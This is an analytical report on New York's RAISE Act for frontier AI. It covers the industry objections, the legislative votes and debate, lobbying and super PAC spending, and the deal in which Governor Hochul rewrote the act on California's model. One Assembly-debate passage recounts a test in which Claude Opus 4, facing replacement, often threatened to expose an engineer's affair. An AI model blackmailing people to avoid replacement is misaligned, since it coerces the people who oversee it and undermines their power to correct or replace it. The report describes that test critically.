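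He pointed out that a company might not get a chance to fix a faulty safety plan before the state took it to court. The June bill had no such grace period. Bores replied that enforcement by the attorney general would be ineffective if companies could escape penalties by correcting a violation after she found it. A short grace period for errors in documents, with none for dangerous releases, might have satisfied both.

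Clark thought companies would report trivial events and neglect serious ones because the definition of a safety incident was so broad and the 72-hour deadline so short. Bores answered that New York's financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents and that the first report could be brief. The text supports him on both the length of the report and the range of incidents, since most events counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. But a company risked a large fine if it failed to report a borderline case and had almost nothing to lose by filing an unnecessary report, so some over-reporting was likely.

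The chapter amendment dealt with this by narrowing the definition. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

Finally, Clark complained that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Bores called this scaremongering. He wrote that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations and that the bill covered only a very small group of rich companies. Gounardes told TechCrunch that Anthropic's criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies.

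The sponsors had the stronger argument, because the bill tied each fine to the severity of the violation and a truly small company could not have spent enough to qualify as a large developer. Clark was right only that the maximum was the same for every large developer. For a company that had spent just over $100 million on compute, the fine for a first violation could have been about 10% of that total, twice the maximum in the March print.

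### Compelled speech

Hedger also argued that the bill might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In 2024 NetChoice had won a federal appeals court ruling against a California law that required online businesses to give their views on how their services might harm children. Hedger thought requiring AI companies to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm raised the same problem.

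Perault agreed that courts would probably reject requirements to speculate about long-term risks. He proposed giving users a short sheet of facts, such as the date a model's training data ends, which would help someone asking about a recent event like last night's basketball game. The sheet would not help the state judge whether a model could assist a terrorist.

The California ruling does not bind federal courts in New York, and much of a safety protocol would be a factual account of a company's own tests and security. But deciding which protections "appropriately" reduce a risk involves opinion. The question still applies after the June bill was amended, because the law still requires developers to publish their safety plans.

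### Would companies leave or withhold their models?

The AI Alliance warned of "a flight of AI developers" from New York. The investors wrote that strict rules would push companies towards other states and countries. Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, claimed in its 18 June *Statement After the Conclusion of the 2025 New York Legislative Session* (2025) that the RAISE Act and other bills would squander the state's position as a leader in AI.

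A developer that moved to Texas would have had the same duties unless it kept its models out of New York altogether. This reach, which the 12 May letter complained about, weakens the other critics' warnings that developers would leave.

The 12 May letter suggested that companies might hesitate to offer advanced tools in New York. Bores told TechCrunch that he saw no economic reason for them to hesitate. He was probably right about most companies, because they would have given up one of the country's largest markets to avoid paperwork that cost them little. A company that thought a court might find its newest model unreasonably risky would have had a stronger reason to hold it back, at least for a time.

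In his Transformer article, Bores pointed to New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies and its 2019 SHIELD Act, which requires businesses to protect New Yorkers' personal data. "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware," he wrote. These laws show that companies will accept security duties to do business in New York. But a bank has branches, staff and a licence in the state, while an AI company can block New York users by changing its software.

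Encode cited three other laws that it said had not caused the exodus opponents predicted. Two of them were poor evidence in the spring of 2025, because Hochul had not signed the health privacy bill and the attorney general had not yet issued rules for the law on children's social media feeds.

The sponsors offered a better comparison in a statement on 21 August. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. Companies that accept such duties in Europe can hardly call a similar safety plan unworkable in New York. But Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models, refused to sign the code. Companies also have more reason to accept the European Union's rules, because its population is more than twenty times New York's.

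It is impossible to tell from the events of 2026 who was right about the June bill, because the chapter amendment replaced its duties almost as soon as they took effect, and the amended law is not yet in force. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still develop models in the state, which is mild evidence against the idea that transparency rules drive developers away. But SB 53 does not ban risky releases, so it is impossible to tell from California's experience how companies would have responded to such a ban.

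### A patchwork of state laws

AI companies sell the same models across the country, and Hedger argued that contradictory state laws would create "an untenable compliance nightmare". Clark also wanted a single national rule, although he said Anthropic would keep working on state bills if the federal government did not act. Frazier pointed out that even if every state passed the same wording, courts in the 50 states could interpret "reasonable" differently.

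Salib replied that one law cannot be a patchwork, and in June 2025 no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk that New York's could conflict with. He expected other states to copy a good law because that was easier than writing their own, and if the resulting laws were a mess, Congress could still override them. The sponsors also preferred a federal law in principle, but Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists."

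By December 2026, three states had such laws, and New York's was modelled on California's. In February the Carnegie Endowment said the RAISE Act harmonised with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) had already welcomed the alignment for the same reason. Salib's prediction that states would copy each other looks right so far, but New York's law matches California's because Hochul insisted on rewriting it. If she had signed the June bill unchanged, developers would have faced two different definitions of a covered company, and a ban on risky releases in only one of the two states.

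Industry groups did not always prioritize uniformity, either. Sources told Transformer that during the negotiations Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. After Hochul signed the bill, the American Innovators Network still complained about a growing patchwork for "small developers". That objection fits the text poorly, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

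Congress was still discussing a national standard in mid-2026. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that would apply most of its requirements to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would override state laws only to a limited extent. The draft uses the revenue threshold already in California's and New York's laws, so those laws look more like a model for a federal standard than an obstacle to one.

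## What was said when the two chambers voted?

Assembly members questioned Bores about the RAISE Act for roughly 90 minutes before they voted on 12 June 2025. The Senate voted the same day. Gounardes gave the only speech there, a short one, and nobody questioned him.

### From committee to floor

The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee held the bill for twelve weeks. According to Open States, it sent the "A" print on 29 May to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills that create penalties. The sponsors amended the bill there on 9 June, producing the "B" print. Two days later the Assembly moved it to the Ways and Means Committee, which reviews bills that might cost the state money. On 12 June the bill passed through both Ways and Means and the Rules Committee and reached the floor. Open States lists no tallies for these committee votes.

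The Science and Technology Committee had therefore approved the bill before the final text existed. The New York State Senate's "A" print of 3 June still contained the annual outside audit and the whistleblower section, so the sponsors must have cut both in the last round of amendments. If the Assembly's "A" print matched it, the committee approved a stricter bill than the one that passed.

The Senate's Internet and Technology Committee never voted on any version of the bill. It had the bill from 27 March until 12 June, when the Senate discharged the bill, removing it from the committee without a vote, and sent it to Rules (Open States records both steps). The Senate was probably not bypassing a hostile chair, since BillTrack50 lists the committee's chair, Kristen Gonzalez, as a co-sponsor. As a result, neither chamber's technology committee voted on the text that became the June bill.

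The late cuts were easy to miss. O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025), a newsletter that covered the end of the session, reported that the bill protected whistleblowers, although those protections had been removed.

### The Senate vote

The Senate convened at 1:38 p.m. and sat until early the next morning. The RAISE Act was number 1889 on its calendar. The three bills before it dealt with property tax exemptions in Nassau County, and the one after it also concerned property tax, according to the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025).

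No senator asked to debate the RAISE Act. A senator who wants a debate says "lay it aside" when the secretary reads out a bill, and the chamber returns to it later. Tony Palumbo, a Republican who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, did this with two bills on the Correction Law that afternoon. The secretary read the RAISE Act's last section, the roll call began, and Gounardes rose to explain his vote.

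The bill passed by 58 votes to 1. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only vote against it and gave no reason.

The Senate's floor record contains no question about what the bill would do. Senators may well have discussed it in private, and New York's two chambers pass many bills without debate.

### What Gounardes told the Senate

In a speech of about 400 words, Gounardes said that AI was advancing beyond anyone's ability to understand it fully, and that leading computer scientists and the heads of AI companies had warned of terrible harm. He said that no law required these companies to have a safety plan and that the RAISE Act would be the first in the country to require one. He was right at the time, but California's SB 53 became law before the RAISE Act did.

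He gave the only account of the bill on the Senate floor, and he described it as just a requirement to write safety plans. He did not mention the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the fines, or the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which was the provision the bill's critics had most reason to fear.

Gounardes also said that he was not talking about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, but about "the most expensive technology being created right now". The bill made no such distinction. Most people use the leading companies' best models through chatbots, and the bill would have covered any of those models that passed its thresholds. The child in the seatbelt comparison that Gounardes published that day would also have been using a chatbot.

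### Amodei's op-ed

Gounardes relied mainly on an op-ed that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published in the New York Times the week before. According to Gounardes, Amodei wrote that his industry was creating something it did not fully understand, and asked the government to require a safety plan, put guardrails in place and help with a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". Gounardes told the chamber, "And that's what we're doing with the RAISE Act today."

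Amodei's op-ed, published on 5 June, opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Edwards's *In 10 years, all bets are off* (2025) reports that he considered the ban shortsighted and overbroad. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and he wrote that in ten years "all bets are off" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that he wanted lawmakers in Washington to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation. Under his proposal, developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt and publish policies for testing them, and disclose what they had done to make a model safe before releasing it.

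| What Gounardes said Amodei wanted | Did the op-ed ask for it? | Did the June bill require it? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety plan | Yes, as published testing policies under a federal rule | Yes |
| Guardrails | It asked companies to disclose their safeguards | Yes, including a ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| A plan for pulling the plug | No | No |

Gounardes described the safety plan fairly accurately. His reference to a contingency plan is harder to explain and could have misled senators, because Bores had deliberately left SB 1047's shutdown requirement out of the New York bill. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could escape their control, but not to be able to switch it off.

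The speech also gave the impression that Amodei would have welcomed the RAISE Act. In his op-ed, he accepted state laws while there was no federal standard, but wanted them to focus narrowly on transparency. Most of the June bill is about transparency, but it also bans risky releases. Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, criticised the bill publicly within days of the vote.

Amodei has since moved towards the position Gounardes attributed to him. In a June 2026 interview with Good Morning America, he called for stronger regulation, including government power to block unsafe releases.

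### Was the technology "fully capable" of making weapons?

Near the end of his speech, Gounardes said the state had to make sure nobody used AI to create chemical or biological weapons, "which this technology right now is fully capable of."

Gounardes made a much weaker claim in his own press release. He repeated OpenAI's forecast that its latest model was only "on the cusp" of helping novices with biological threats, and he cited no evidence about chemical weapons. Seven weeks later, Gounardes and Bores quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", which again describes a danger that was still growing.

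Gounardes could have made a strong and accurate argument using the company he had just cited. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. That uncertainty is a good reason for a company to write a safety plan and for the public to want to see it.

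The exaggeration probably changed few votes, because the roll call had already begun. But nobody else spoke, so it went into the record uncorrected.

### The Assembly debate

Bores faced real questions, mostly from Republicans. Steven Otis, the Democrat who chaired the Science and Technology Committee, spoke in favour of the bill.

Jake Blumencranz asked about the bill's definition of critical harm, which had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. If a model brought down a plane, he said, a crash with 87 passengers would fall short of the threshold, while one with 110 would meet it. Bores replied that existing law already dealt with liability after a disaster, and that the number was meant to define the extreme cases developers had to plan for. Blumencranz said this was still "a little arbitrary", and Bores agreed that picking any number involves a choice.

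Bores's answer is consistent with the bill, which did not base its fines on the number of deaths. He could have added that a model able to crash a plane carrying 87 people could presumably crash a fuller one, so a developer would have to guard against both. The smaller crash might also have been a reportable safety incident if the model had acted on its own and the crash was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

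Brian Maher asked whether a company could be punished for using Excel to sort names alphabetically, since the order might disadvantage people from some ethnic groups. Bores said it could not, because the bill created no new right to sue, its definition of artificial intelligence did not cover sorting a list, Excel was far below the thresholds for a frontier model, and the bill had no clauses on bias. All four reasons are correct, and Maher's question would have suited a bill on automated hiring.

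Lester Chang doubted there was a serious danger. He said he could see companies using AI in marketing, fashion and animation, but "I don't see deaths." The threats he recognised were scams and the theft of money and secrets. Bores answered that bioterrorism worried him more, and that AI could also help defend against cyberattacks. Daniel Norber was concerned about frightening the public with talk of a "Terminator 2 scenario", and asked whether other states were agreeing to this kind of regulation.

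Michael Novakhov asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent. Bores again gave bioterrorism as an example, and said that models sometimes resisted being shut down, even to the point of blackmail. He was almost certainly referring to an Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4, which Amodei had also used in his op-ed. The researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and let it read emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The result is disturbing, but Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

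Mary Beth Walsh asked whether a federal law would be preferable, and Bores agreed that it would. She also asked whether the bill would help or hinder AI development in New York. Bores thought it would help by protecting the industry from its own mistakes.

### The one-employee estimate

Bores repeatedly cited a memo from an opponent of the bill when he spoke about the cost of compliance. He said the memo had estimated that a company would need "one full-time employee". This was an effective answer because legislators could assume that an opponent had no reason to understate the burden.

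The memo was probably Will Rinehart's article from the day before. "One full-time employee" fairly summarizes its first-year estimates, but these were weaker evidence than Bores made them sound, because they were guesses generated by AI models and Rinehart was describing the March version of the bill.

### The Assembly vote

The Assembly passed the bill by 119 votes to 22. Open States has no roll call for that vote, but a count by party published soon afterwards adds up to the same total, with Democrats in favour by 95 to 0 and Republicans by 24 to 22. The same count has Senate Democrats in favour by 37 to 1 and Senate Republicans by 21 to 0, which agrees with the official Senate record. The Assembly split is therefore probably right, though the Senate match supports it only indirectly.

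In a post that night, which O'Donnell Solutions reprinted, Bores called the bill "bipartisan". This was fair, since more than half of the Republicans who voted in the Assembly supported it, as did every Republican who voted in the Senate. The bill would have passed without them, because Democrats alone supplied more than the 76 votes needed in the Assembly and the 32 needed in the Senate. The full vote in each chamber exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

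The Senate had no debate and only one vote against the bill. Debate in the Assembly may have increased opposition there, but the opposition could just as easily have prompted the debate, because members who already dislike a bill are the most likely to ask questions about it.

### Which outside arguments reached the floor?

The Assembly heard short versions of several arguments from the letters and op-eds about whether catastrophe was a realistic prospect, how much compliance would cost, whether Congress should act instead, and whether the bill would hurt New York's industry. Chang's doubts about catastrophe came closest to the dispute among researchers, but he argued from the uses of AI he could picture, and Bores answered with examples of danger. Neither is reported to have raised the question of whether such dangers were a few years or several decades away, which was where the experts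 differed.

The reported exchanges do not include the harder objections to the bill, such as the AI Alliance's warning about open-weight models, the complaint that training compute is a poor measure of risk, and the problem of deciding when a risk becomes "unreasonable". No member is reported to have asked why the audit had been dropped from the bill three days earlier.

These gaps could have mattered in court, because New York judges sometimes consult a sponsor's statements in debate when the wording of a law is unclear. If the June bill had survived, a company could have argued for a narrow reading by quoting Bores's remark to Blumencranz that the bill was about "the extreme cases." A judge would most likely have had to decide what made a risk unreasonable, and Gounardes's speech would not have helped with that.

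## How did Hochul and the sponsors reach an agreement?

The Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 but did not send it to Governor Hochul until December, so supporters and opponents had six months to lobby her. They bought advertising, wrote letters and raised money for her 2026 re-election campaign. On 9 December her office sent the sponsors a complete rewrite of their bill, and ten days later she and the sponsors had a deal.

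### Lobbying and advertising against the bill

Most of the traceable spending came from the American Innovators Network, the coalition backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found in state disclosure records that the Network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One firm, J Strategies, agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions.

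The Network also advertised to the public. On Facebook it portrayed the bill as bad for startups and supplied a form letter to send to the governor. On X it warned that overregulation "could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs." It also texted New Yorkers, according to David Dayen of The American Prospect, a political magazine.

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, joined in on 23 November with ads titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, asked these three universities and others whether they knew about the ads, and none answered the question. Their membership is therefore poor evidence that they opposed the bill.

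| Advertiser and platform | Period | Cost | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network, Google | Late June to early October | Almost $60,000 | Shown over 6 million times |
| American Innovators Network, Facebook | June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | Shown about 2 million times |
| AI Alliance, Meta's platforms | From 23 November | Probably $17,000 to $25,000 | Possibly over 2 million people |

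The Network's figures count how many times its ads were shown, so a person who saw an ad ten times is counted ten times. Some of its Facebook ads also ran before the June vote, when legislators were the audience that mattered.

These ads and the lobbying contracts cost roughly $400,000 in total. On the day of the signing, the sponsors wrote that opponents had spent "millions" (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). The itemised sums are lower, but they leave out the big companies' own lobbyists. Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

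### Unions, parents and advocacy groups

Supporters had less money than opponents but sent legislators more letters. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that 73 of the 79 letters submitted backed the bill, though such a count mostly reflects who organised a letter-writing campaign.

Bores found an ally in the Public Employees Federation, a union of state workers. In November he and its president, Wayne Spence, published an op-ed asking Hochul to sign the bill (Bores and Spence, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, 2025). They argued that public employees exist to keep people safe and that a catastrophe caused by AI would undermine that work, but they made no argument about jobs.

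Other supporters compared AI to social media. On 17 November a coalition including the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, wrote to Hochul that the bill contained the basic protections lawmakers had failed to enact when social media was new. Tech Oversight Project (2025) lists this letter and another, dated 12 December, from more than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media.

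In a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, the parents asked Hochul to sign the bill "as passed". They wrote that it would require a company whose model encouraged self-harm in minors to fix the model before release. The June bill would not have required this, because its ban covered only critical harm, meaning disasters on a much larger scale. The parents had good reason to want safer chatbots, but the RAISE Act was the wrong bill for that. They also praised the bill for not creating a new bureaucracy, which Hochul and the sponsors agreed to add a week later.

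By then the bill's supporters were less worried about a veto than about amendments. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a guide posted on LessWrong in December, noted that a prediction market gave the bill an 80% chance of becoming law. But that 80% included outcomes in which Hochul removed almost everything in the bill. The guide asked New Yorkers to phone her office and name a provision they wanted to keep.

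### How the sponsors used Europe and California

Bores and Gounardes tried to show that developers could comply with rules like theirs. On 21 August, after dozens of developers had signed the European Union's code of practice, the sponsors said this proved that talk of unworkable safeguards "was always a lie" (New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025). They described the signing as voluntary, which it was, but the code is a way of complying with European legislation that binds developers whether they sign or not. Signing it was also little evidence of how they would cope with New York's ban on risky releases.

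Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, which gave the sponsors a better example. The same day, they said that California had "done its part" and that it was New York's turn. They also said the RAISE Act, "like California's new law", made sure developers had a plan to avoid endangering the public, and that the two states together could create a "de facto national standard" (New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, 2025).

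This argument made a veto harder to defend, since a Democratic governor in the home state of the AI industry had just signed a similar law. The industry could also use it to propose an alternative to a veto. If the two measures did the same simple thing and the aim was a national standard, New York could copy California's text. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, made this case in December, saying that by aligning with California, "we help create the de facto national standard" (Tech:NYC Digest, 2025).

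Some groups, including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, still hoped to stop the bill altogether and were pressing Hochul in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). But people close to the bill had told Transformer in October that they thought a veto was unlikely after SB 53 and expected the industry to try to weaken the bill instead.

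### Leading the Future and Bores's race for Congress

In November, Bores himself became a target of Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants federal AI rules to override state ones. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Bores's former employer, Palantir, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act*, a copy of a CNBC report.

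On 17 November its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, announced that they would spend millions of dollars to keep Bores out of Congress. They cited the RAISE Act as the reason, calling it a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that he got a call about it the day before, and that three weeks later the group put the amount at $10 million or more.

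Bores used the threat to raise money, asking for donations from people who "don't want Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy". He told CNBC that if the group was afraid of regulators who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves."

The primary became a contest between two camps in the AI industry. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favouring regulation, some of them with money from Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, one of the pro-Bores groups, objected to the idea that it was Anthropic's tool, telling the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million (Newsday, 2026).

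Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. He led Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* described the result as one of Leading the Future's first wins in a competitive race.

The group probably cannot take credit. Lasher was already the favourite, with endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million on him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who he said was polling in single digits before they began (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin's organisation had supported the RAISE Act, so he had reason to call the attacks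 a failure, and nobody knows how Bores would have done without them.

Leading the Future also did not gain an opponent of regulation, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. On election night, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way."

None of this had happened when Hochul made her decision in December 2025. She knew then that a group with over $100 million had singled out the sponsor of a bill on her desk, and that she would be up for reelection the following year.

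### Hochul's rewrite

The Legislature formally delivered the bill on Tuesday 9 December. Hochul sent back her proposed changes the same day, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State obtained the draft, which replaced the entire bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53 (Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025).

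Hochul's version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the rule for distilled models. "They just let China off the hook," a source told Issie Lapowsky, who broke the news of the rewrite in Transformer. This was an exaggeration, because DeepSeek's cheap models would probably not have brought the company under the June bill. Her revenue threshold was a bigger concession, since it excluded any company, Chinese or American, that built a powerful model before it had substantial sales.

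Another of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. The largest developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so copying that law would mainly have allowed New York's attorney general to punish them too. A second enforcer can be useful if the first is slow or reluctant, but adding one was a small gain from a bill the Legislature had passed by large majorities.

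Legislative leaders refused a straight copy. Three people who knew about the talks told City & State that neither side seemed willing to compromise and that a veto looked likely if the rewrite was Hochul's final offer. Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on safety or "cave" to the "Big Tech and VC bullies" behind Trump's efforts to block state AI laws (Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*).

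Hochul turned out to be willing to bargain, although Lapowsky's sources described her message as "Take it or leave it." Opening bids often sound like this, and people unhappy with the rewrite had an interest in making her look inflexible.

Hochul and the sponsors had little time to agree. City & State gave her deadline as 19 December and Lapowsky as 20 December, while Dayen thought she had until the end of the year. If the talks had failed, the sponsors would probably have had to start again in January with the same governor, and Hochul would have had to explain vetoing a bill that almost the whole Legislature supported.

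### Did the pressure cause the rewrite?

The industry had asked for what Hochul proposed. Samuels publicly urged her and the sponsors to align the bill with California's law, SB 53, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported that lobbyists had negotiated changes to bring it closer to that law. Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. He also said that he and Bores had "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and joked that the ads and text messages claimed "the RAISE Act will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate."

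Hochul's motives are harder to establish. One person who had seen her changes said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Bores believed the super PAC intended to scare her, and described the campaign against him as "a message to the governor" that she might be next.

Leading the Future's first attack ad appeared in the same week as Hochul's rewrite, more than six months before the primary. It accused Bores of writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators". Adam Kovacevich, whose Chamber of Progress had asked Hochul to veto the bill, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs spend money partly to send "a signal to other politicians." The timing and his comment make it more likely that the group was trying to influence politicians like Hochul, but they don't show that she responded. The ad came too late to explain much of a draft she sent that week, so if the super PAC did influence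 her, its November announcement is a more plausible cause.

Fundraising is another possible explanation. Ron Conway, a technology investor who backs Leading the Future, had opposed the bill for months. He and Samuels helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco, according to San Francisco Public Press, which cited The New York Times. (The Public Press also wrote that Leading the Future donated to her campaign, but Dayen names only Conway and Tech:NYC.) But supporters of the bill raised money for her too. On 3 October Bores co-hosted an event at a Manhattan restaurant that raised nearly $250,000.

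Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul delayed acting on the bill to collect as much campaign money as possible from both sides. No document supports this, and New York governors usually leave controversial bills until December, which could also explain the delay. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Transformer, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, which complicates the idea that she simply gave the lobbyists what they wanted. Perhaps other companies asked for more, or perhaps her staff had little time and found it easiest to copy a law that another Democratic governor had already signed and that the main companies were preparing to follow. She could also have sincerely preferred matching laws, since the arguments for them can be judged apart from who makes them.

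### Trump's executive order

During the talks, on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her rewrite, President Trump issued an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state laws. The White House had begun drafting an order in November but put it on hold. Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress had failed to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

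Trump's executive order could not repeal state AI laws, but it directed federal agencies to challenge them, partly through a new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department, and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the government to use two main arguments against a law like New York's. One was that required safety disclosures are compelled speech, an argument NetChoice had made to Hochul in June. The other was that New York was in effect regulating how companies run their models nationwide, and that the Constitution leaves such regulation to Congress.

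The firm described a third argument, that laws against biased results force models to give false answers. The RAISE Act had no provisions on bias, so this argument would not have applied to it.

Both sides in Albany could use the order. Samuels cited it the next day as a reason to match California, since two large states with the same rules would come close to the single standard that Trump said he wanted. It helped the sponsors by making a veto politically riskier, since a Democratic governor who rejected an AI safety bill a week after Trump had told states to stop passing such bills would have seemed to be taking his side. This may have made Hochul more willing to compromise, but that is a guess based on her situation, and she had said throughout that states should act because Washington had not.

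### What each side gave up

Bores said that he, Gounardes and Hochul reached the agreement during the week of 15 December. The main terms, with her opening position for comparison, were these:

| | June bill | Hochul's proposal | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
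| Unreasonably risky releases | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if people were in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

Hochul won on the two most important terms, the ban and which companies the act covers. She and the sponsors started $29 million apart on fines for repeat violations, and they settled on a figure $2 million above her proposal.

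The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also restored the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, whereas Hochul's draft had required a report only once the company was certain (City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). In exchange, they accepted California's narrower definition of an incident, so companies will have to report fewer events.

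Gounardes made this concession reluctantly. His communications director, Billy Richling, told San Francisco Public Press that the senator had made the theft of a model's weights reportable before anyone was hurt to "close a loophole" in California's approach. The agreement dropped that provision. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," Gounardes said of Hochul's office, which preferred the California model.

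Legislators also strengthened the rules on safety plans by changing a few words. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" various risks, while New York's agreement requires them to describe in detail how they "handle" those risks. The new verb is a small improvement, because a company can approach a risk just by discussing it.

The agreement also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, issue regulations and publish an annual report. Developers will fund it through fees. The June bill included no such office, and it is unclear which side proposed it. Gounardes counted it among the sponsors' gains because it has broader authority than California's equivalent. The office can add to the rules without a new vote in the Legislature, so this part of the deal could expand more than any other.

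### The signature and the memo

Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the approval memo she attached made her signature conditional on the promised amendments. BillTrack50 lists the memo as number 76 of that year.

In the memo, Hochul described the changes as "certain clarifications" and mentioned standardised safety frameworks, the 72-hour deadline and the new office. She also promised that a company reporting an incident with a model someone else had modified could explain the limits of what it knew. This partly addressed the critics' complaint that developers can't see what happens to their models after release.

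The chapter amendment went well beyond "clarifications." It ran to 455 lines, more than twice the length of the law it replaced, and San Francisco Public Press found that the amendment's industry-friendly provisions matched California's text by about 95%. In her account of the agreement, Hochul did not mention that it removed the ban on risky releases or replaced the compute spending threshold with one based on revenue.

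The sponsors were not much more forthcoming. In their press release that day, they cited the June bill by number and then listed duties from the agreement, along with the new office, as if that bill already contained them. They did not mention that the Legislature would first have to pass a second bill, or that the ban would be removed.

Sponsors introduced the agreed chapter amendment in January, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March. Richling had told San Francisco Public Press that missing that date would mean the whole legislative apparatus was not doing its job. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, eight days after that deadline.

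### Who claimed to have won

Almost everyone involved described the result as a success. Hochul wrote on X that she cared about protecting New Yorkers from AI's harms and that the federal government did not. In her official statement, she said the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. In January, Newsom called California's law, SB 53, "a template for the nation" and said New York had "adopted our approach".

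Bores called the signing "a major victory" and said it had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". The only other such law in December 2025 was SB 53, and the sponsors had a reasonable case that theirs was stronger on deadlines, repeat fines and the new office. But the signed law was far weaker than the bill they had written. Gounardes was more measured by January, when he told San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome but didn't regard it as the end of the conversation.

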